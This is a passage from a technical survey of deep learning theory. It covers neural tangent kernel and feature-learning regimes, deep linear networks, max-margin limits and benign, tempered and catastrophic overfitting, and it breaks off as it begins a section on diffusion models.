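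*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) goes further and drops the assumption that the examples are independent. It assumes instead that the inputs have a joint probability density, which rules out degenerate cases such as two identical inputs. Digital images violate this assumption because their pixels take only 256 values, but adding a tiny amount of random noise makes them satisfy it. The theorem covers only the training loss, and the random-label experiments show that a good fit to the training data does not guarantee generalisation.

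## Simplified networks and training rules and the proofs that need them

Gradient descent on a general neural network is hard to analyse even when the inputs are Gaussian. Most proofs therefore also restrict the network, its starting weights or the length of training. These restrictions separate quantities that would otherwise change together.

### Why training is hard to follow

Suppose that a two-layer ReLU network f, with input weights w₁, …, wₘ and output weights a₁, …, aₘ, trains on half the sum of squared errors, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Theorists often replace gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously. The input weights of hidden unit r then change at the rate

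dw_r/dt = −a_r Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · 1[⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ > 0] · xᵢ.

The factor 1[⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ > 0] equals 1 if unit r is active on example i, meaning its input is positive, and 0 otherwise. The activation pattern is the full record of which units are active on which examples.

The errors determine how the weights move, the weights determine the activation pattern, and the pattern and weights together determine the errors on all the examples. The output weights a_r usually change as well. If the activation pattern and the output weights never changed, the network would be linear in the remaining weights, and training would be ordinary least squares. If the errors never changed, each hidden unit would move independently of the others. Neither condition holds in general, so theorists look for settings in which one of them nearly holds.

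### The neural tangent kernel

One approach is to make the network nearly linear in its weights. The chain rule gives the rate at which the output on any input x changes under gradient flow:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name, usually shortened to NTK. K measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but K depends on the current weights and so normally changes during training.

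If K did not change, training would be easy to solve. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples, and let K also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between them. Then dr/dt = −Kr, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). With eigenvalue 10 it halves every 0.07 units of time, and with eigenvalue 0.1 every 6.9 units. Jacot and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason for early stopping, since training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error goes to zero, and the final prediction on a new input is

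f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network at the start, X the training inputs and y their labels. This is linear in the labels, so the random-matrix methods for linear models can give its test error.

To see why K can stay fixed, take a two-layer network with unit-length inputs. Its output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, and its first-layer weights start as standard Gaussians. The gradient with respect to w_r is ±x/√m if hidden unit r is active on x and zero otherwise, so K(x, x′) is ⟨x, x′⟩ times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs. In a wide network, this fraction starts close to (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between the inputs, which gives a half for identical inputs and a quarter for perpendicular ones.

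K can then change only if units switch on or off. The speed of w_r is at most the sum of the absolute errors divided by √m. If the errors decay exponentially, w_r moves a total distance of at most C/√m, where C = √n · ‖r(0)‖/λ and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. A unit can switch on or off on example i only if ⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ starts within C/√m of zero, and at most a fraction 0.8·C/√m of the units start that close. Making the network a hundred times wider cuts both bounds by a factor of ten.

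The output still changes by about 1 whatever the width, because each of the m units moves by about 1/√m and has an output weight of size 1/√m, and m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Jacot and colleagues make the same point for deeper networks, where each activation changes less during training as the width grows, but the combined effect of these changes remains large. Because each unit moves so little, the hidden layer responds to each input almost as it did before training, so the network has not learned new features.

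The bound on movement assumes that K stays near its starting value, which happens only if the weights move little. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this circularity for ReLU networks by proving both together. Suppose that some weight vector moves further than the allowed distance, and consider the first moment when this happens. Until then K has stayed close to its starting value, so the errors have decayed exponentially and the total movement is below the allowed distance, which is a contradiction. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018) uses a related argument for SGD. It compares the true gradient with an artificial one computed from a fixed activation pattern, and shows that the two agree for longer as the network gets wider.

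This argument needs an enormous width. Suppose the labels are ±1. The average eigenvalue of K is a half, so λ is at most a half. Since ‖r(0)‖ is at least about √n, C is at least about 2n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, C is at least about 100,000, and the bound on the movement of a weight vector falls to 1 only when the network has at least about ten billion hidden units. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers any depth, but only in the limit of infinite width and up to a fixed training time. It also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they expected the result to hold without this assumption.

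### Two infinite-width limits

The factor that scales the output determines whether an infinitely wide network learns features. If the factor is 1/m instead of 1/√m, each unit's gradient is smaller, so theorists raise the learning rate in proportion to m. To change the output, each unit's weights then have to move by an amount that does not shrink as the width m grows.

| | Output factor 1/√m | Output factor 1/m |
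|---|---|---|
| Output before training | Random, of constant size | Tends to zero |
| Movement of each unit's weights | About 1/√m | Constant |
| Change in the output | Constant | Constant |
| Kernel during training | Fixed | Changes |
| What a theorist must solve | A linear equation for n errors | An equation for the distribution of weights across units |

The first limit is the lazy regime, or NTK limit. The second is the feature-learning regime, also called the rich or mean-field regime. This second limit is still simpler than a finite network because it describes the units only as a population, but the equation for that population rarely has an explicit solution. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists first found this limit for two-layer networks, and work published in 2020 and 2021 extended it to any depth. They conclude that the NTK limit is probably not the right one to study,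 because hidden representations do not change in it.

A finite network can also be in either regime. If its output is multiplied by a large number α, its weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output, so the linear approximation is better. Simon and colleagues demonstrated this by training a student network with 200 hidden units to match a teacher network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When α = 30, they barely moved, though the loss still fell.

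Infinite depth has a similar ambiguity. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running total. If the corrections are scaled by 1/depth, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, and if they are scaled by 1/√depth, it changes like a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits and that theorists do not yet know which limit matters more.

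### How far real networks depart from the kernel

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared neural networks with their neural tangent kernels. The main task was distinguishing dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic dataset resembling CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, and used the same scaling and optimiser for the network and the kernels so that all of them would agree at infinite width. They fitted the test error with a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. The last column below is calculated from β.

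| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Kernel of the same network at its starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The gap therefore grows with the amount of data. It persisted when Vyas and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 1,024 channels, replaced SGD with full-batch descent, or removed momentum or early stopping. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the network's exponent to 0.262, and tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333. *Is deeper better?* (2020) had likewise found that the test error of wide networks approaches the kernel's when the learning rate is small enough. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

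Vyas and colleagues tested whether a kernel can describe a network whose features change for a while and are then fixed. They extracted the kernel from a network trained on n images and fitted it to the same images, and its test error closely matched the network's. But a kernel taken from a network trained on 64,000 images and fitted to training sets of other sizes had an exponent of only 0.097, so the kernel must keep improving as the training set grows. During training, the kernel was nearly constant for only about 140 batches, or half a pass through the training set. It then improved steadily for as long as they measured it, until the training error was below 5%.

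These experiments cover convolutional networks on two image tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every task behaves this way. But the experiments show that the NTK can give the wrong rate of improvement even on easy images. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that the activation patterns of a ReLU network were unstable during training, whereas the lazy regime requires them to stay almost fixed.

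The kernel may still predict relative difficulty. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the match between a task and the kernel at the starting weights is a good guide to which tasks are harder for deep networks to learn. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked the kernel of a network learning handwritten digits. The kernel's size changed greatly after the first 30 epochs (passes through the data), but the ranking of how strongly training on one digit affected predictions for the others stayed fairly stable. For example, training on a 4 affected predictions for 9s much more than for 0s.

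### Is language-model fine-tuning nearly linear?

The strongest case for the kernel outside theory is fine-tuning, which means training a trained model further on a new task. Such a model already has good features and may need only a small adjustment. Simon and colleagues cite two works as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to the linear regime.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They also fitted the pretrained model's kernel to the same examples. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently achieved at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also passed their two tests of kernel behaviour: the linearised model recovers at least half of the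 improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel changes little.

How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning depends on the prompt, the text that turns the task into a fill-in-the-blank question. On some tasks, the kernel was within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning when a prompt was used and up to 16 points behind without one. To explain this, Malladi and colleagues prove that if a wide enough pretrained model could already solve the prompted task perfectly, its initial errors and the changes that fine-tuning must make would both shrink to zero as the width grew. Their counterexamples fit this explanation. In classifying types of question, where the prompt was just a colon, fine-tuning on 64 examples per class reached 93.2% accuracy and the kernel 77.8%.

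Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half of an improvement is a weak standard. They also tested one small model with very few examples, conditions in which a linear approximation is most likely to work.

The second work, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), studies how a training step on one response changes the probability of others. This requires less than near-linearity throughout training, because a single small step is always approximately linear, whatever happens to the kernel later. In the thesis that includes this research, Ren writes that its consistent trends rely on the relative influence of examples staying stable, and describes this condition as much less strict than a fixed kernel. The paper therefore gives little support to the stronger claim that the whole of fine-tuning is linear.

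Newer work tends to prove linearity under added conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) shows that, for regression problems, the kernel of a wide attention-based network stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, accept that fine-tuning is not always near-linear and add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Their bound on how far the weights move is proportional to the training time t without the penalty, which replaces the factor t with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, a quantity that never exceeds 1/λ. But their bound on the difference between the outputs of the real and linearised models still grows with t, and too strong a penalty makes fine-tuning less effective.

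Even if fine-tuning were exactly linear, the theory would take the pretrained model's kernel as given, so it would explain how the model reuses existing features for a new task but not how pretraining produced them. To study how features form, theorists need settings in which the kernel changes.

### Removing the non-linearity

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, which is linear in the input but not in the weights, because the two weight matrices are multiplied together. It can represent only linear functions, as in linear regression, but training follows a different path.

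Let M be the average of yxᵀ, the correlation between outputs and inputs, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁Σ) and dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ.

Two assumptions make these equations solvable. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that Σ is the identity matrix, so all the input coordinates have equal variance and no correlation. The singular value decomposition then splits M into modes, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a strength σ. The second assumption is an aligned start, in which the initial weights follow the same directions as M. Each mode then has its own hidden unit, with an input weight a and an output weight b, and nothing else affects it:

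da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. The strength that the network has learned is s = ab = a², so ds/dt = 2a · da/dt, which gives

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s), with solution s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt)),

where s₀ is the starting strength. The solution is an S-shaped curve. The mode is half learned when the denominator equals 2, at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). From s₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at t = ln(2999)/6 = 1.33, and a mode of strength 1 at t = ln(999)/2 = 3.45. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength.

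In a single-layer linear model, a mode's learned strength s follows ds/dt = σ − s, where σ is its target strength. Starting from zero, every mode is half learned at t = 0.69 regardless of σ, so the sequential learning of modes comes from the second layer. It also comes from a change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For one mode with layer weights a and b, the NTK is a² + b² = 2s, which grows 3,000-fold as s rises from 0.001 to 3. In the lazy regime, it would stay constant.

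Simon and colleagues credit this analysis to a 2014 paper by Saxe and colleagues. Smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches strengthen the tendency to learn a few strong modes first. Learning strong modes first may help generalisation if the signal forms strong modes and the noise weak ones. From the same start, a noise mode of strength 0.1 would not be half learned until t = 23, so stopping training at t = 5 would leave it almost unlearned.

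The aligned start is a fairly mild assumption, because the strong directions outgrow the others even from a tiny random start. When the weights are tiny, the product W₂W₁ is negligible and the equations become dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀM and dW₂/dt = MW₁ᵀ, so the weights along a mode of strength σ grow roughly as e^(σt). Whitening is a more restrictive assumption, because without it the term W₂W₁Σ can mix the modes, and the pixels of real images are strongly correlated. A deep linear network also cannot fit arbitrary labels when there are more examples than input dimensions, so it cannot reproduce the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10.

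### Freezing the output weights

To study interpolation in a network that is non-linear in its input, theorists often keep the ReLU and simplify the training instead. In the proofs on two-layer networks by Frei and colleagues and by Kou and colleagues, the output weights stay at fixed positive or negative values, the input weights start very small, and each step of gradient descent uses the full training set. With the logistic loss, a step with learning rate η adds

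(η/n) · a_r Σᵢ gᵢyᵢ · 1[⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ > 0] · xᵢ

to w_r, where gᵢ is the same per-example factor as in Frei and colleagues' proof, near 0 for a well-fitted example.

Each weight vector is therefore always its starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs. The coefficient of xᵢ never decreases if a_r and yᵢ have the same sign, and never increases if they have opposite signs. The proofs freeze the output weights because, if a_r could change sign during training, the coefficients could rise and then fall, which would make them much harder to bound.

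The proof is then by induction on the training step. It assumes bounds on the coefficients and on gᵢ up to some step, and shows that they hold at the next. Suppose the inputs are nearly orthogonal and unit r is active on example i.

- If a_r and yᵢ have the same sign, the step raises ⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ by an amount proportional to gᵢ‖xᵢ‖². The other examples change it by much less, so the unit stays active on example i.
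- If the signs are opposite, the step lowers ⟨w_r, xᵢ⟩ until the unit switches off on example i. The example then no longer affects the unit, and its coefficient stops falling.

The activation pattern can change, but only in a direction known in advance, so the proof does not need the very large width that the NTK argument requires. Kou and colleagues track the signal and noise coefficients separately. Frei and colleagues use a leaky activation function, which has a positive slope everywhere, so no example ever stops affecting a unit.

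Starting from small random weights ensures that what the network learns soon outweighs them. It also removes the dependence between errors at first, because all the outputs are near zero and every gᵢ is close to a half. Full-batch descent uses every example in every step. With SGD, the proof would also have to control the random order of the examples.

Freezing the first layer instead would give a random feature model, whose training problem is convex. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* notes that gradient descent can reach zero training loss in both cases but learns different functions.

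A proof can let both layers train if its other assumptions are stronger. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, assume a balanced start, in which the norm of each unit's input weight vector w_r equals the absolute value of its output weight a_r. Gradient flow preserves this balance because ReLU(z) equals z times its slope, which makes ‖w_r‖² and a_r² change at the same rate. As a result, no output weight changes sign, which freezing the output weights would also guarantee.

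The data are orthogonally separable, meaning that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Weights that start at size ε stay below about √ε for a time proportional to log(1/ε). During this time the network's outputs are almost zero, and each unit rotates independently towards the examples of the class that matches the sign of its output weight. By the end, the two classes activate different units, and the network behaves like a separate linear classifier for each class.

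Min and colleagues acknowledge that the data assumption is strong. Raw images violate it because pixel values are never negative, so the inner products between images are never negative either. But they find that simple real data satisfy it approximately, and their experiments match the theorem even without balanced initialisation.

### Training without a time limit

Another group of results concerns only the end of training. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) has this property, with power L. If such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the logistic loss further. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

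To see which direction the weights take, we can write each example's correct-label output as ρᴸqᵢ, where ρ is the length of the weight vector and qᵢ is the margin the example would have if the weights had length 1. When the outputs are large, the loss on example i is about exp(−ρᴸqᵢ). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, then once ρᴸ reaches 10, the loss on the first is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the loss on the second. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margin, and training increases that margin. Simon and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2020 that the direction converges to a maximum-margin solution. For a linear classifier, this is the one that separates the classes by the widest gap. For non-linear networks, the proofs guarantee only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, so a better solution may exist elsewhere.

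These theorems need few assumptions about the data beyond a network that fits the training set, but training can take unrealistically long to approach the limit they describe. For a linear classifier with one weight ρ and one example at x = 1, gradient flow on the exponential loss gives dρ/dt = e^(−ρ). Starting from ρ = 0, this gives ρ = ln(1 + t), so the weight reaches 10 at about t = 22,000 and 20 only at about t = 485 million. For linear classifiers in more dimensions, the error in direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. A network trained for a normal number of steps may therefore be far from the limit.

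For the orthogonally separable data of Min and colleagues, the early alignment gives an explicit limit in which each class has its own maximum-margin direction, computed from that class's examples alone. The hidden-layer outputs for each class lie along a single line, and the lines for different classes are perpendicular. This is a form of neural collapse, the tendency of the last hidden layer to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. Earlier proofs of neural collapse had mostly treated the hidden-layer outputs as free variables, with no input data.

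## Benign overfitting in linear and kernel models

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Gradient descent from zero converges to a solution with an explicit formula, so researchers can focus their proofs on how the label noise affects predictions.

### Where the noise goes

Suppose each label is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². If the inputs have more coordinates than there are training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit all n labels. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. If X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and y the list of their labels, it is

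θ̂ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹y.

Its excess error is its mean squared error on new examples minus σ², the error of the true weights θ*.

Take inputs with one strong direction, of variance 1, and D weak directions, each of variance v. The labels depend only on the strong coordinate. Let s be the list of the training examples' strong coordinates. When D is far above n, the weak parts of the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with squared length about Dv, so XᵀX is close to ssᵀ + Dv·I, where I is the identity matrix. The formula then gives the weight on the strong direction as

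θ̂₁ ≈ ⟨s, y⟩ / (‖s‖² + Dv).

This is ridge regression on the strong coordinate alone, with a penalty of Dv that comes from the data. The weak weights fit the remaining residual, which is mostly noise.

The noise disturbs the strong weight, which adds about σ²/n to the error on new inputs, as when estimating any single number from n noisy labels. It also determines the weak weights, whose squared length is about nσ²/(Dv). A new input has variance v in each weak direction, so these weights add a random term with variance v · nσ²/(Dv) = σ²n/D to its prediction. But on a training example they reproduce the leftover noise in full, because they were computed using that example's own weak components.

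The total is about σ²(1/n + n/D). With n = 100, this is 0.02σ² for D = 10,000 and 0.51σ² for D = 200. The second figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because 200 weak directions are too few to make 100 inputs nearly orthogonal.

### Effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

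r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

R₀ is the effective dimension from the near-orthogonality proofs, and like it, both ranks fall below the number of directions counted when a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. The theorem states that the noise adds an error of order

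σ²(k*/n + n/R), with R = R_{k*},

with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. If k* is at least a constant fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant times σ². In the example r₁ = R₁ = D, so k* = 1 as long as D is at least bn and Dv is not too large, and the theorem gives the same sum as before.

The proof also generalises the hidden ridge penalty. When r_k ≥ bn, the weak directions' contribution to XᵀX has, with high probability, all n eigenvalues within a constant factor of λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …, so it acts like a multiple of the identity.

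The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input, that the noise has thin tails and a variance bounded away from zero, and that the inputs are a linear transformation of a vector with independent, thin-tailed components. The neural tangent kernel does not meet the last condition because its features do not come from independent components, and Bartlett and colleagues say that their results do not apply directly to it.

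Overfitting is benign in this setting if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all tend to zero. The weak variances must therefore fall slowly enough for R to be much larger than n, yet their sum must stay small compared with n. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, only a very narrow range of decay rates meets both requirements. For example, when the variances are proportional to k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

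Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the dimension is high but finite. Suppose the variances decay exponentially and a little isotropic noise adds variance v to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance pv is small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n. If pv were exponentially small, the decaying variances would exceed v in a number of directions comparable to n, making k* too large.

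### The cost to the signal

The hidden penalty shrinks the signal as well as the noise. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use a standard approximation from random matrix theory that makes the size of this effect explicit. The effective penalty κ solves

λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + κ) + … = n.

The interpolator keeps a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the true weight in direction i, so it keeps most of the signal where λᵢ is well above κ and little where it is well below. If S is the sum of the squares of these shares, the noise adds σ²S/(n − S) to the error. For D = 200 this is about 1.0σ², twice the rough figure above.

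The table applies the approximation to the example with n = 100 and D = 10,000.

| Variance v of each weak direction | Total weak variance | Share of the true weight kept | Error from lost signal, relative to the signal's variance | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.020σ² |
| 0.001 | 10 | 91% | 0.8% | 0.018σ² |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 25% | 0.013σ² |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9% | 83% | 0.010σ² |

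Larger variances in the weak directions slightly reduce the damage from noise, but eventually they prevent the model from recovering the signal. The theorem therefore also requires r₀, here 1 + Dv, to be small compared with n.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weak directions. Adding 0.01 to the variance of 100 of the 10,000 weak directions in the first row changes no variance by more than 1% of the largest one. But it raises the error from noise from 0.02σ² to 0.19σ², because the noise now concentrates in those 100 directions. Imanov and colleagues prove that such a change can turn benign overfitting into a lasting error of about 0.17σ², even as the change shrinks to zero relative to the whole covariance matrix. An estimate of the covariance that is accurate overall can therefore be wrong about whether overfitting is benign, which depends on the number of directions with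 variances near κ relative to n.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The limits so far let the dimension grow with the number of examples, but in practice the task usually stays fixed while the training set grows. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error in this second limit. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the best possible value, catastrophic if it grows without bound (or, in classification, rises to the level of random guessing), and tempered if it settles in between. Tempered and catastrophic overfitting are both harmful in the sense that the error stays at least a constant above the best possible.

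*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered overfitting in terms of information. Every interpolator stores the same amount of label noise. With two classes and a tenth of the labels flipped, this is 0.47 bits per example, or about 23,000 bits for 50,000 examples. In benign overfitting, none of this noise affects predictions on new inputs, while in tempered overfitting a fixed fraction does.

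Kernel regression can show all three behaviours. It is linear regression on the kernel's eigenfunctions, with the eigenvalues as the variances, so the approximation with κ applies again. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) with α > 1, then S/n tends to 1 − 1/α as n grows. The noise therefore adds (α − 1)σ² to the error, and overfitting is tempered. For inputs in d dimensions, the Laplace kernel (which decays exponentially with distance) and the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network on a sphere have α = 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is about σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, and it overfits catastrophically. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all of these kernels benign, but the model then no longer interpolates.

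Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in finite dimension whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for benign overfitting without a penalty. Their theorem relies on the approximate error formula, which treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, but their simulations agree with the theorem.

They then measured the behaviour of neural networks by flipping a share of the training labels and increasing n. Wide ResNets (a type of deep convolutional network) trained until they fitted every label did not approach the best possible error on two-class or ten-class CIFAR-10. Their test error rose with label noise and levelled off as n grew. In the classification experiments, the curves of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines of slope one, so flipping 10% of the labels lowers accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. On a two-class version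 of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, networks approached zero error as n grew, despite the flipped labels, when training was stopped at the best moment, but not when they were trained to interpolation.

In one experiment, a ReLU network with four hidden layers of width 500 learned a constant function from labels with Gaussian noise. During training, its test error first fell almost to the best possible value, then rose once the training error dropped below the noise level. The final test error was a constant that did not shrink with more data.

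The data sets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks. Still, the results suggest that interpolating networks typically show tempered overfitting, and that benign overfitting is therefore a poor general explanation of why networks succeed on noisy data.

### Fixed dimension

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, February 2026) shows that tempered or worse behaviour is unavoidable for a broad class of smooth interpolators in fixed dimension d. Roughness is measured by the Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order k, with size measured by an average of p-th powers. The result covers every function that fits all the labels and has a norm within a factor γ of the smallest possible. With high probability over a large enough training set, each of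 these functions has an excess error of at least Cγ^(−pd/(kp−d)), where C does not depend on the training set size n.

The case d = 3, k = 2, p = 2 shows why. The n training points are typically about n^(−1/3) apart.

1. One can fit the labels by placing a narrow bump of the right height on each point. Each bump has a squared norm of about n^(1/3), so the smallest-norm interpolator has a squared norm of at most about n^(4/3), or n^(1/3) per point.
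2. A constant fraction of the points have bad labels and lie at least a constant times n^(−1/3) from their neighbours.
3. The squared change of a function between two nearby points is at most a constant times their distance times its squared norm in that neighbourhood. Around most of the bad points, the function therefore stays close to the wrong label up to a distance of c·n^(−1/3), for some small constant c.
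4. Each of these neighbourhoods has a volume proportional to 1/n, and their number is proportional to n. Together they fill a constant share of the input space however large n is.

The theorem requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. The inputs must fill a bounded region with a density bounded above and below, the labels must be noisy everywhere, and the best possible predictor must itself be smooth. The constant C depends on d, so the theorem is consistent with benign overfitting when the dimension grows. The bound weakens quickly for rougher functions. In the example it falls as γ^(−6), so doubling the allowed norm makes it 64 times smaller. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that some specially initialised two-layer networks interpolate harmlessly in fixed dimension, since a function with sharp enough spikes can return to the correct value close to each noisy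 point. The behaviour between fixed and very high dimension remains an open question.

### Interpolators that prefer few features

How noise spreads over many weak directions depends on using the ordinary (ℓ₂) norm. Boosting builds a predictor by repeatedly adding to the weight of whichever feature best matches the remaining error. With very small steps, it instead ends at the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the ℓ₁ norm), which uses at most n features.

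*When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) analyses this interpolator for p independent Gaussian features of equal variance and labels that are pure noise. The interpolator's excess error is of order σ²/log(p/n), compared with σ²n/p for the minimum-ℓ₂-norm interpolator. Ignoring constants, these are 0.22σ² and 0.01σ² with 100 features per example, and 0.11σ² and 0.0001σ² with 10,000. The ℓ₁ error falls slowly because the noise stays in a few features with large weights, and halving the error requires squaring p/n.

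The same slow rate holds when a few strong directions carry a signal and the many weak ones have equal variance. Overfitting is still benign here by the usual definition, since the error tends to zero when p grows faster than n, but this is of little practical use. When p/n stays fixed, the error does not tend to zero.

Su and colleagues propose stopping boosting when the largest correlation between a feature and the remaining error falls to twice the level expected from noise. The stopped predictor achieves the best possible rate for signals with a bounded sum of absolute weights, provided that its own sum stays within a constant factor of the signal's. They do not prove that this condition holds. The rule also needs an estimate of the noise level.

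Whether interpolation is benign can depend on the input distribution as well as the norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that minimum-ℓ₁-norm interpolation can behave very differently in this respect on Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

### A signal along the strong direction

How easily a model learns a target aligned with the strongest direction in the data depends on how strong that direction is, according to Li and Sonthalia's exact formula for inputs with one strong direction. Suppose this direction has variance 1 + γ, every other direction has variance 1, and the number c of dimensions per training example grows. The table gives the exact excess error without label noise for c = 100 and a target along the strong direction with a true weight of 1.

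| Extra variance γ | Excess error | Share of the target's variance | Verdict as c grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 1.9 | 97% | Tempered |
| 100 (= c) | 25 | 25% | Catastrophic |
| 10,000 (= c²) | 0.97 | 0.01% | Tempered |
| 1,000,000 (= c³) | 0.01 | 0.000001% | Benign |

The hidden ridge penalty κ, which is about c here, explains the pattern. The interpolator loses a fraction of about c/(γ + c) of the weight on the strong direction, and the error is roughly γ times the square of that fraction. When γ = c, it loses half the weight on a direction whose variance grows with c, so the error is about c/4.

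The word "catastrophic" is misleading here. As a fraction of the target's variance, the error falls steadily down the table. A model that recovers 75% of the variance is better than one that recovers 3%, but their order in the taxonomy is reversed. This happens because the taxonomy is defined by absolute error, which suits a fixed target but not one whose scale changes in the limit.

A target orthogonal to the strong direction gives tempered overfitting, however strong that direction is. A partly aligned target also gives tempered overfitting once γ grows faster than c², because the interpolator never learns the unaligned part of the target. Li and Sonthalia also trained three-layer ReLU networks on targets that depend to different degrees on the strong direction and on the background. Alignment was harmful when the dependence on the strong direction was weak or very strong, and helpful in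 between. This matches the linear theory on when alignment helps, but the experiments do not test the verdicts in the table.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images or other data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Its network learns the score, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data, from training examples with varying amounts of added Gaussian noise. In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still estimate the true score well.

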